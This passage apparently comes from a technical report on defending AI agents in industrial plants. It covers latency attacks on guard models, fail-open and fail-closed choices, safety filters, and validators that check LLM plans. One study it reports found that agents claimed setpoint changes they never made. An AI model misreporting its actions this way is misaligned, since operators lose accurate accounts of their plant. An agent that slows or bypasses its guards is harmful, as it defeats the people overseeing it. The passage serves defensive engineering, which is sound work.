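When there is a lot of raw data, limited network capacity is a reason to analyse it on the device. One stream of 4,800 Sampled Values a second, at about 150 bytes each, takes up nearly 6 Mbit/s, so sending ten streams to an outside detector would need almost 60 Mbit/s. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi* (2026) tested on-device analysis in an industrial setting. The device analysed the video and sent only alerts and brief descriptions, so network congestion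 could not delay its decisions.

A guard that runs in the cloud must receive all the data it checks. The examples in MobileGrail are payments, messages and medical records on a phone's screen. In a plant, the data could include setpoints, alarms and control logic. Moving the guard on site keeps this data private only if the agent also runs there, because an agent in the cloud already receives the data.

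An attacker can also bypass a remote guard by disrupting the connection to it, if the agent's commands go through unchecked when the guard is unreachable.

### Latency attacks and work budgets

A latency attack uses an input crafted to make a model compute for longer. In many of these attacks, the input looks ordinary and has a normal size but creates far more work inside the model (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*). An altered image can make an object detector process thousands of objects that aren't there. A document with a hidden puzzle can make a language model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. The final answer may still be correct, so a monitor that checks only answers would miss the attack. A limit on the number of requests would also miss it.

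A guard model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so attackers can try to slow it down too. If several agents share the guard, all of them may have to wait. Simpler defences are harder to slow down. A MAC check does the same work for every message of a given length, and the neural network in Alemayehu and colleagues' flood detector always reads exactly 16 records. An attacker can still try to overload the gateway by sending more traffic, since at 2.9 ms per check it can do at most about 345 checks a second.

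Gu and colleagues show how to estimate whether a slowdown would matter. Suppose a decision normally takes a total time T, one stage accounts for a fraction f of it, and the deadline is D. If an attack makes that stage A times slower, the decision is late when

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

The dispatch agent from the section on latency budgets needs 32 s to decide and 5 s for its guard, with a deadline of 300 s. T is 37 s and f is 0.135, so an attacker would have to make the guard about 54 times slower for the agent to miss the deadline. The detector in the scheduling example has a much smaller margin. If its work grows from 30 to 41 ms, the three tasks together need 101 percent of the processor, and the detector falls further behind with each run, which delays its alarms. Control still meets its deadlines because it has priority.

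Some published attacks may be less practical than their largest figures suggest. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues retested four attacks on object detectors and found that they did not transfer between versions or sizes of the detector, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model the victim uses. No comparable retest exists for attacks on language models and agents.

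As a countermeasure, Gu and colleagues favour a work budget, a fixed limit on how much work may enter a computationally heavy stage. The limit has to apply before the stage begins, because a detector that examines 19,000 possible objects saves no time by reporting only the best ten. TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects in video, limits the number of objects before the software starts matching them between frames. Under attack on a Jetson, this limit alone cut the matching time from 140 to 13 ms. With two further measures, the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100 to 0.7 percent.

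A guard model needs caps on both its input and its output. The input cap limits the time it spends reading. An output cap of 20 tokens keeps the example guard's writing time near 0.9 s, because each token takes one step. The software that runs the model has to enforce both caps. A model instructed to answer briefly may still write too much.

The main advantage of work budgets is that they don't require the system to recognise an attack. A crowded scene or a difficult question can take as much computation as a malicious input, so measuring computing time may not distinguish them. In one set of tests that Gu and colleagues cite, the attacks evaded detectors in more than 98 percent of cases. But a budget also cuts off legitimate inputs that need too much computation. A long fault report during a real emergency could exhaust the guard's budget.

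The designer then has to decide whether to allow or block a command when the guard runs out of time to check it. Allowing it would give attackers a way past the guard, while blocking it would let them stop the agent whenever they liked. For an agent that adjusts setpoints, blocking is usually better if a conventional controller can keep the process steady in the meantime.

Separate limits for each stage may not be enough, because an attacker can stay just below each one and still overload the whole system. Attackers can also exploit systems that answer easy cases on the device and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. In an attack called GateDrain, slightly altered images made the device's model uncertain, and the share of images sent to the cloud rose from 46.3 to 99.9 percent. In a simulation of a nearly full cloud service, the attack made the slowest 1 percent of other users'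 requests take about ten times as long.

Limiting the total number of requests from unverified devices protected the service against a flood of requests from many false identities. The time within which 99 percent of legitimate requests finished fell from about 1.7 s to 85 ms. However, the service rejected 52.1 percent of legitimate requests from unverified devices, up from 2.8 percent, and those devices had to rely on their own smaller models.

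## Availability: when stopping an attack stops the process

Blocking a suspicious command or shutting down a machine can cause the outage an attacker wanted. Some processes can stop at any moment without harm, but even one stop damages others.

### Availability and safe states

A system is available if it does its job whenever people need it, and safe if it doesn't hurt people or damage property. A process can stay in a safe state without causing harm, but it may have to stop working to reach that state.

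Once a metal-forming press's moving parts have come to rest, it can stand idle for a week. The company loses production but nobody gets hurt, so the press is safe even when it is unavailable.

A glass furnace holds molten glass at about 1,500 °C and runs continuously for years. It stores enough heat to get through a short interruption, but during a long one the glass solidifies and the lining can crack as it cools. The safe state is therefore closer to idling, with the burners on and production stopped.

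Availability is part of safety for a power grid because the grid has no harmless way to stop. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and operators can disconnect a damaged line or some customers to keep the rest of the grid in balance. A complete blackout may protect the generators, but it cuts off hospitals and water pumps. Restarting can take many hours because most power stations need electricity from the grid to start.

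A plant's safety instrumented system responds to dangerous measurements, whatever their cause. A security team often has to decide earlier whether to intervene, while the process is still running normally and an attack is only suspected.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a security check breaks down, a system that fails open lets commands through unchecked, and a system that fails closed blocks them. Plant engineers use the same words for valves, with a different meaning. A fail-open valve opens when it loses power or air pressure and lets fluid flow. Cooling-water valves usually fail open and fuel valves fail closed. An open electrical breaker, by contrast, stops the current.

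A relay whose key has expired can no longer verify message authentication codes. It can fail closed, rejecting all messages it can't verify, but then it discards genuine trip orders and a fault on the line keeps damaging equipment. If it fails open and accepts those messages, anyone on the network can trip the breaker with a forged order. Failing closed is easier to accept if a second relay measures the current and can trip the breaker without a message.

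The right choice can also differ between commands on the same device. An operator's emergency stop should get through even when the check is unavailable, but an agent's request to heat a reactor should not. NIST warns that badly configured access rules can prevent an operator from taking corrective action in an emergency.

Blocking a command leaves the previous one in force. In the tank example, an agent might open the inlet valve, and a failed check might then block its command to close it. If the level starts at 1.0 m, the tank overflows 50 s after the valve opens. A designer can prevent this by giving each command an expiry time. If the valve starts closing automatically after 20 s and takes 10 s to close, the level stays below 1.3 m.

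### What common IT responses do to a plant

Security teams in offices have a standard set of responses to a suspected intrusion, most of which have side effects in a plant.

| Response | Running process | AI agent that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | May lose readings, alarms or trip orders along with the malicious messages | Works with old or missing data |
| Isolate a network | Local control loops continue, but people outside can no longer see or adjust them | Stops if its model runs in the cloud |
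| Reboot a device | Has no control from that device until it restarts | May forget or repeat a half-finished task |
| Revoke credentials | May lock out operators or devices that share the account | Can't read data or send commands, but its earlier setpoints remain |
| Install a patch | Often needs a restart, and may behave differently afterwards | May fail if a tool or data format has changed |
| Scan for weaknesses | Old devices may slow down or crash | Receives late or missing readings |

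A 30 s reboot would hardly matter on an office computer, but if the tank's PLC rebooted with the inlet valve stuck open, the level would rise by 0.3 m in that time.

Revoking an agent's credentials is less disruptive, but it can still cause harm if it interrupts a task. For example, if an agent is switching from one cooling pump to another and loses access after stopping the first but before starting the second, the process has no cooling. It is safer for the agent to request the whole switch with one command and for the PLC to carry out the steps. The agent also needs its own account, so the company can revoke its access without locking out the operators.

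In July 2026, as part of a programme called CI Fortify, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), CISA and other agencies published a guide to isolating vital OT from all other networks. Operators should be able to keep running in isolation for an extended period, according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026). This can mean working without the internet, vendors or service providers, as TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* explains. A cloud-hosted agent would then be unavailable. An on-site agent might also fail if it has to contact a licensing server, a dependency that Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to look for.

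Disconnecting a network does not remove an intruder who is already inside, as Duncan Greatwood, who heads the security company Xage, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Disconnecting also does not remove malicious instructions already in an agent's memory. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security says some old systems cannot be isolated at all without serious operational problems (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

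### When is a shutdown worth the cost?

Suppose an alarm has sounded, and p is the probability that the attack is real. A shutdown costs C_false if there is no attack. Carrying on costs C_miss if there is one, where C_miss is the extra loss compared with shutting down in time. A shutdown is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) · C_false < p · C_miss

which gives the threshold

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

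If a needless shutdown costs $200,000 and a missed attack costs $2 million, the operator should shut down when the probability of an attack exceeds 0.2 / 2.2, or about 9 percent, even if the alarm is probably false. If a shutdown costs $200,000 whether or not the attack is real, and $2 million is the total loss from a missed attack, the threshold is 10 percent, because missing an attack then costs only $1.8 million more than shutting down.

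With the 9 percent threshold, shutting down at every alarm is worthwhile only if there are fewer than ten false alarms for each real attack. Suppose a plant expects one attack in ten years and its detector would catch it. One false alarm a year would put the plant right at that limit. One a month, a lower rate than many of the detectors described earlier achieve, would mean 120 false alarms per attack, and p would be only 0.8 percent. To justify a shutdown, the operator would then need further evidence at least 12 times as likely during an attack as in normal operation.

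A cheaper response has a lower threshold. If disconnecting the agent and returning to conventional control costs $5,000 in lost efficiency, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent. An alarm from the detector with monthly false alarms then justifies disconnecting the agent, but not stopping the plant. This assumes that disconnecting the agent would prevent the whole loss, which is true only if the attack works through the agent.

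The formula omits the danger of the shutdown itself. Stopping and restarting take equipment through temperatures and pressures that it rarely reaches otherwise. If one shutdown in 1,000 led to a $50 million accident, that would add $50,000 to the average cost of a shutdown and raise the threshold to about 11 percent. Where people could get hurt, dollar costs are a poor basis for the decision. The formula also leaves out costs to others, such as a utility's customers, and the option of waiting a few seconds for better evidence.

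Attackers can also exploit the rule by provoking false alarms. Ten needless shutdowns cause as much loss as the one attack the defence should prevent. Being more certain of an attack does not solve this, because the attacker may want the shutdown. The substation check that discarded legitimate messages when flooded with traffic had a similar weakness. A plant can make such attacks harder by shutting down only after two independent signs of an attack, such as unusual network traffic and an unexpected change in pressure.

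### An agent that decides when to reset machines

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to make such decisions without a person. They built a software replica of an industrial network, with three supervisory computers and two PLCs that control two simulated water tanks. The attacker starts in the company's office network, breaks into a supervisory computer, learns how it controls the PLCs and then tampers with a tank.

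The agent can't see the attacker. Every 30 s it receives six counts of the data packets crossing different parts of the network, and it chooses one of these actions:

- do nothing
- reset one of the three supervisory computers
- reset one of the two tank processes
- reset everything in the supervisory and control networks

A reset reboots the target and changes its login details and network address. This removes the attacker's access but can interrupt the process. Anything that communicates with a reset PLC, including another AI agent, needs the new address to reconnect.

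Le and Stadler expressed the trade-off between security and availability in points. The agent loses 10 points for each period in which a tank is corrupted, and up to 3.5 for each supervisory computer the attacker has reached. It also loses 2 points for resetting a computer and 3 for resetting a tank process. The penalty for a complete reset is therefore 12 points, little more than the penalty for one tank being corrupted for 30 s. That may be reasonable for water tanks, but a glass furnace would need a much higher penalty for resets.

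The researchers ran the replica for 40,000 periods of 30 s, about 14 days, to learn how attacks change the traffic. A full model would have needed around 100 million measurements, so they assumed that the traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing. Training the agent in a faster simulation then took about an hour on a laptop processor.

The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them every period. In simulation, it had lower total penalties than a fixed threshold rule against all three types of attacker: one that headed straight for the tanks, one that explored first and one that avoided recently reset machines. The threshold rule works much like the calculation above. If its threshold equals the 3-point penalty for a reset, it resets a tank when the probability of corruption exceeds 30 percent.

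On the replica, the agent faced each attacker in 20 runs of 50 minutes. Its costs were higher than in simulation but close to the average for an idealised agent that saw everything the attacker did. Two versions that used only recent packet counts, without the 500 guesses, did worse.

That result depends on knowing how the attacker behaves. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. A real defender would rarely have such a model. Le and Stadler did not test the agent against other kinds of attack or on other networks, so its success against three known strategies is weak evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar one.

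They also left operational safety to future work, in which they plan to add safety constraints and test the method on an industrial testbed. The agent gets no information about the water level, so it could reset a tank process at a dangerous moment. The model treats every reset as immediate, although real equipment takes time to restart. The 30 s interval could also be too long, because detection and the decision together had to finish within about 40 s in the earlier tank example.

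### Outages caused by security work

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It caused a memory error that crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many repeatedly crashed and restarted, which disrupted hospitals and airlines.

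CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*), but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The CrowdStrike outage seems not to have disrupted the power grid. The grid operator for much of the central United States told Public Power Current that its operations were unaffected, and New York's operator said that its grid and markets were running normally. Energy Central's *Did NERC CIP compliance protect utilities from the CrowdStrike update?* offers a likely reason. US reliability rules require utilities to test malware-protection updates for their more important control systems before installing them. Its author,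 the consultant Tom Alrich, thinks utilities were safe because they did not allow automatic updates. His evidence is thin, since it is only that he had not heard of any utility whose OT failed.

Alrich adds that utilities have backup control centres and must practise switching to them every year. But a backup would not help if it installed the same faulty update at the same time.

In November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had three days of disruptions on its internal network for classified messages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after patching (quoted in Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The patches fixed vulnerabilities in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software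 vulnerability*. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important capabilities still worked.

Neither case shows how often security work stops a plant, but many plants use Windows computers for operator screens and databases. If those crashed, the PLCs could keep the process running, but the operators would no longer see what it was doing. An AI agent that gets its data from the same computers would stop receiving it.

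NIST advises owners to test changes away from the live system and install them in stages. If a plant with 40 operator stations updates two and waits a day before updating the rest, a fault like CrowdStrike's disables two stations instead of 40. Untested malware protection can also block necessary control actions without crashing anything.

Delaying patches leaves known weaknesses open, and this is becoming riskier. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* warns that attackers use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Under NIST's guidance, an isolated system may be able to wait for the next planned outage, while equipment exposed to the internet may need patching sooner. Until a device is patched, its owner can often use a firewall to block access to the vulnerable function.

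### Returning to conventional or manual control

An agent is easier to switch off than the process it controls, provided something else can take over. CISA and its partners recommend that owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and that their incident plans include ways to bypass or replace the agent. The replacement can be a person or a fallback controller, such as the PID loop that previously ran the process.

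Suppose an agent has the steam valve on the amine column 60 percent open when the company disconnects it and the PID controller takes over. The column is 3 °C too cold, and the controller's proportional term adds 4 percentage points of valve opening per degree, or 12 in total. If the integral term starts at zero, the valve closes from 60 to 12 percent and the column gets even colder. The controller can keep the valve at 60 percent by starting the integral term at 48, because 48 + 12 = 60.

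If an attacker had chosen the 60 percent, a smooth handover would carry the attacker's value over to the controller. In that case, the controller needs a safe starting value that the agent cannot change. It also needs trusted setpoints, since a PID loop will hold a dangerous temperature as steadily as a safe one. A later section explains how a safety filter can make the switch automatically.

A PID loop is no help if its sensor readings are false or its PLC is compromised. People may then have to read local gauges and turn valves by hand, which is slow and takes many workers. If each control loop needs one minute of attention every five minutes, one person can manage five loops, and a plant with 200 loops would need 40 people on every shift. If agents let each operator oversee a larger area, as Honeywell expects, a plant is more likely to have too few people for manual control.

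In a SANS Institute survey, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd. The others may still manage partial manual operation, or full manual operation for a shorter time. But SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), which covers more than 330 industrial security professionals, found that organisations often took weeks to recover from incidents, even though they detected nearly half of them within a day.

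Operators also lose manual skills if an agent does the work every day. CISA and its partners suggest training them to check an agent's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage readings and their own senses. Crowell reports that CISA also wants operators to practise switching to manual control in drills, because a written plan is not enough. A plant could switch its agent off for one shift a month, which would also show whether the old PID settings still suit the process.

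## Physical actuation: checking what the agent does

A check just before a command reaches the equipment can block a dangerous command regardless of why the agent issued it. A prompt injection, a stolen password and an honest mistake can all lead to the same request to open a valve, and one check on the valve covers all three. Detecting manipulated inputs is harder because attackers can keep inventing new manipulations, whereas physical limits, such as the level at which a tank overflows, stay the same.

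A safety filter is a simple, fixed check between the agent and the actuators that blocks or changes commands that would take the system outside safe limits. Comparing a level with a limit takes far less than a millisecond, whereas the example guard model on an edge board took most of a second to produce a result. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the filter also does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not verify the filter again each time that controller changes. This suits AI agents, because a company may replace the underlying model often and cannot verify everything it might do.

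The argument for relying on a filter has four premises:

- Engineers can specify which states are unsafe.
- The filter's sensors report the true state of the process.
- The filter's model of the process is good enough to predict where a command leads.
- A safe alternative exists whenever the filter refuses a command.

### Range limits, rate limits and interlocks

A range limit keeps a command between two fixed values, and a rate limit restricts how fast it can change. Suppose an agent may set a column's temperature between 115 and 125 °C and change it by at most 1 °C every ten minutes. If the setpoint is 120 °C and the agent requests 140 °C, the range limit reduces the request to 125 °C and the rate limit allows only 121 °C at first. The setpoint needs at least 40 more minutes to reach 125 °C, which gives operators time to notice.

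An interlock allows an action only if some other condition holds. In a lift, for example, it keeps the doors shut while the car is moving. In a plant, it may prevent a pump from starting until its outlet valve is open.

These checks need no model of the process, and a PLC can run them in every scan. But a fixed limit on a command ignores the state of the process. In the tank example, opening the inlet valve is harmless at a level of 1.0 m and dangerous at 1.45 m, and a limit on the valve alone would treat both cases the same way. An interlock can keep the valve closed above a set level, but the engineer still has to choose that level.

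### Switching to a trusted controller in time

The Simplex design combines the agent with a conventional controller that engineers have verified and a decision module that switches between them. The agent runs the process for as long as the verified controller could still return it to a safe state.

The decision module has to distinguish states that are allowed from states that are recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time to avoid the wall.

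In the tank, the trusted controller's rescue is to close the inlet valve, which takes 10 s. At 0.01 m/s the level could rise by 0.1 m in that time, so the filter must act by

1.5 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.4 m

This is slightly cautious. With the flow shrinking evenly as the valve closes, the level stops at 1.45 m.

The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of calculating this margin from the fastest possible rate of change and the length of one time step. For the tank, with a check every 2 s, the margin is 0.02 m and the module must switch at 1.38 m. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, looks two check periods ahead so that the trusted controller is certain to run before the system leaves the safe region. That would mean switching at 1.36 m.

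In the original attack, the level reaches 1.4 m after 40 s. The CUSUM detector with one false alarm a year needed 35 s on average, so the filter is no faster. But the filter doesn't need time to detect an attack, because closing the valve at 1.4 m is right whether or not there is one.

If the agent regained control as soon as the level fell below 1.4 m, it could reopen the valve at once, and the valve might open and close endlessly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such rapid switching wears out actuators. *SOTER* avoids it by handing control back only inside a smaller, safer region, which for the tank could be below 1.2 m.

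A similar system saved the life of a student F-16 pilot in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 s. The collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up. It always performs this manoeuvre, which engineers could verify beforehand, and it did not need information about why the pilot had stopped responding.

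But even "do not hit the ground" was hard to specify. The system must stay inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. Its requirements ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Plant operators might likewise switch off a filter that keeps overriding a useful agent.

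Engineers have already set the thresholds at which an industrial plant's safety instrumented systems act, which makes it easier to design a filter for the agent's actions. These thresholds cover known hazards with a measurable limit, such as a limit on pressure or level. It is much harder to design a filter for a dangerous mixture that no sensor measures.

Simplex needs little computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends it for real-time systems with limited resources, but notes that safe switching depends on how well engineers have worked out the recoverable region. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the trusted controller run in every control cycle. If they share an edge device with the agent, they need priority over the agent, and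 an operating system crash would disable all three. Running the decision module and trusted controller on a separate PLC avoids this.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts the agent gradually as the process approaches a limit, instead of taking over all at once. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method. The engineer defines a function h(x) of the process state x that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter then allows only commands for which

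dh/dt ≥ −αh

This is the version with a constant α, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses. The value of α sets how fast the process may approach the limit. Far from the limit, where h is large, the process may move towards it quickly, but at the limit h is zero and may not fall further. In the worst case h shrinks as h(0) · e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never becomes negative. A process that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, as long as the model is right and the actuators can carry out the commands.

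For the tank, h is 1.5 m minus the level. With the outlet closed and a base of 2 m², the level rises at half the inflow q, so the condition becomes

q ≤ 2α · (1.5 − level)

The table uses α = 0.1 per second and an agent that keeps asking for an inflow of 0.02 m³/s.

| Level | Largest permitted inflow | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.1 m³/s | Passes the request |
| 1.4 m | 0.02 m³/s | Just passes the request |
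| 1.45 m | 0.01 m³/s | Halves the inflow |
| 1.49 m | 0.002 m³/s | Cuts the inflow by 90 percent |
| 1.5 m | 0 | Closes the valve |

The filter always sends the permitted command closest to the agent's request. With a single limit on the process and no limits on the actuators, a short formula gives this command. With several limits, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle, and the designer has to include the worst-case solving time in the latency budget.

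### Weak actuators and wrong models

α has to suit the speed at which the valve closes. At 0.1 per second, the filter starts to restrict the inflow at 1.4 m, and a valve that takes 10 s to close is just fast enough. At 0.5 per second, the filter doesn't start until 1.48 m. The level then rises by another 0.05 m while the valve closes, so the tank overflows at 1.5 m, even though the formula rules this out.

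Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, examine conflicts in which the limits on the process and the actuators leave the filter with no permitted command. For systems described by linear equations, they give tests that engineers can run before installing the filter. These tests show where a permitted command exists and whether a different setting would help.

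Disturbances also weaken the guarantee, so that it covers only a relaxed version of the safe region, according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). If the level might end up 20 mm higher than the model predicts, the engineer can set the limit at 1.48 m instead of 1.5 m.

A margin does not help for long if the model omits something important. Suppose a faulty pipe that isn't in the model leaks 0.004 m³/s into the tank. After the filter closes the inlet valve, the level keeps rising at 2 mm/s, so a 20 mm margin lasts 10 s. The filter would then need a drain it can open.

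Some processes, such as a glass furnace or a power grid, have no safe stopped state comparable to a closed valve. A filter for such a process must refuse commands early enough that a safe choice still remains, a property Hobbs and colleagues call viability. This makes the filter more restrictive, because it has to forbid some states that would be harmless if the process could stop.

### A language model without authority to act

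Recovering from a fault can take several steps, such as sending liquid through a bypass and then lowering a setpoint. A language model can plan these steps, but it may name equipment that doesn't exist or ignore what an actuator can do. In their June 2026 tutorial, Vyas and colleagues therefore treat it as a planner without authority to execute anything. Conventional controllers keep running the process, and recovery works as follows:

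1. Software gathers the state of the plant, the detected fault and relevant facts from a database of how the equipment fits together.
2. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format.
3. A separate validator accepts or rejects the proposal.
4. If the validator accepts it, the plant carries it out. Otherwise the model receives the reason and tries again.
5. If the model runs out of attempts, a conventional fallback takes over.

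The validator processes a structured command, so a hidden instruction in a document cannot manipulate it as it might manipulate a guard model. The instruction can still cause the language model to propose a harmful command that the validator's rules allow.

A symbolic validator checks the agent's proposal against the structure of the plant. It verifies that the named pump exists, that the plant can move from its present operating mode to the proposed one, and that the valve positions match that mode. These checks take almost no computation, but they do not show whether the action would work. For example, a temperature setpoint may be within its range but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open.

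A simulation-based validator would catch that error. It copies the plant's state into a digital twin, applies the proposed action and calculates what happens next. The action passes only if the simulated plant reaches a safe state soon enough and stays there. Even a short simulation takes up most of the time available for an attempt, so it makes sense to run the symbolic check first and simulate only the actions that pass it.

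In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested this design on two simulated plants. On a chemical reactor, with at most five retries, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable recovery in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. A call to the model took 2.1 s and 2.7 s on average, respectively, but whole runs took 52 s and 43 s. Both models are small and old by now. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes but could be much slower.

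Retrying with feedback can correct a slip, but it does little when the model has misdiagnosed the fault. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average and succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and retries did not fix any of the other six. The tutorial therefore suggests stopping when the same kind of failure recurs, instead of only counting attempts. It also recommends telling the model which limit it broke, by how much and on which actuator.

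Ignoring other delays, n attempts take

T = n · (t_model + t_check)

If each model call takes 2.1 s and each symbolic check takes 10 ms, six attempts (the original and five retries) take about 13 s. If each check is instead a 10 s simulation, they take about 73 s. The tank example leaves about 40 s for detection and the decision together, so only three simulated attempts would fit even if detection were instant.

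The digital twin can test an action only against faults that someone has already modelled. Engineers are more likely to have modelled a worn pump than an attacker who has changed several settings at once. Such checks are also unusual. Al-Refai and colleagues identify the limited use of formal verification and runtime monitoring as a recurring gap in all four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems.

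### Live runs on an air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on real equipment. Their plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research dries and conditions the air in a test chamber, as industrial dry rooms require. It consists largely of commercial machines run by a PLC, and several research groups use it every day.

The agents could change the plant through only one write path. A safety layer checked each command in this order:

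1. Is the setpoint on the list for this run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the largest permitted step, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time between changes?

If the command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and logged it. It also logged every refusal.

Before the live runs, four open-weight models with 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters read data and diagnosed incidents replayed from the plant's records. A plant can run such models on its own computers. The four models avoided the most likely misjudgement in 61 percent of trials, and adding a text that described the plant raised this to 80 percent. With this text, the smallest model scored higher than the largest did without it. That is encouraging for sites with little computing power, but the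 models did not control anything in these tasks. The live runs used only the largest of the four, GLM-5.2, and a closed model, gpt-5.6-sol.

The agents brought the air into the target band in 12 of 14 live runs. All eight runs that adjusted humidity succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six that adjusted temperature succeeded, after about an hour. The other two began with an unusually warm chamber. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. In the other, the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its cumulative limit, and the run ended after 41 minutes when the layer had refused five commands in a row. Neither run shows whether the agent could have reached the target.

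The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. These refusals make the agents look less reliable than they were, because Joo and Kim had not told them which setpoint they could use or what its limits were, and they had to learn this from the refusals. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. This suggests that an agent that knows a plant well may try to use every control relevant to its goal.

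The agents controlled the plant more reliably than they reported their own actions. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent reported five changes over more than three hours without issuing any commands, and for four of them it gave values it said it had read back from the plant. An operator who relied on the agent's account would have been misled, but the layer's log was correct.

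The study shows that such a safety layer can keep agents within its limits on real equipment. It included no attacks on the agents, the sensors or the safety layer, and it did not test whether an attacker could do harm within those limits.

### When the filter's readings are false

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge that let staff monitor the filling and an independent high-level switch that should have stopped it automatically. From about 3 a.m. the gauge showed an unchanging level, although petrol was still flowing in at 550 m³ an hour. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* reports that the tank should have been full by 5:20. The switch also failed, so petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded.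 IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, reports that 43 people suffered minor injuries and about 2,000 were evacuated.

This was an accident, but a false reading from an attacker would have the same effect. A safety filter connected to that gauge would have allowed filling to continue. The alarms that used the gauge failed with it, and the separate switch was in the wrong position, according to an analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

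The depot also had software that could compare the intended change in a tank's level with the measured change. The Joint Research Centre notes elsewhere that nobody seems to have set it up correctly for Tank 912. If it had been working properly, it would have had more than two hours to raise an alarm. *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, from the board that investigated the accident, calls for overflow prevention that is both independent and automatic. Tank 912 had a device meant to be both, so regular testing matters as much as the design.

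Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that if an attacker may control any s sensors, a filter can determine the true state with certainty only if it could still do so after any 2s of them are removed. A tank whose sensors all measure the level directly therefore needs at least three sensors to withstand one false reading, and five to withstand two.

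With fewer sensors, the filter can look for a command that is safe in every state the readings allow. Suppose one of the tank's two sensors reports 1.2 m and the other 1.45 m. Either could be right, so the filter closes the inlet valve, which is safe at both levels. An attacker could therefore stop the filling by raising one reading. In a boiler, where too little water is as dangerous as too much, there may be no command that is safe for both readings.

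The method also assumes a known maximum number of sensors that give false readings. One attacker could compromise all three sensors if they are the same make and share a network and password. A float switch wired directly to the valve is less precise than a networked gauge, but an attacker cannot change its reading over the network.

### Harm within the limits

Commands that are each permitted can together cause harm. Suppose the filter lets an agent raise the tank's level setpoint by at most 0.05 m at a time. Six such increases can raise the level from 1.0 to 1.3 m, leaving much less time to stop a later attack. If the filter also keeps the setpoint within 0.1 m of the value an operator last chose, it blocks the third increase.

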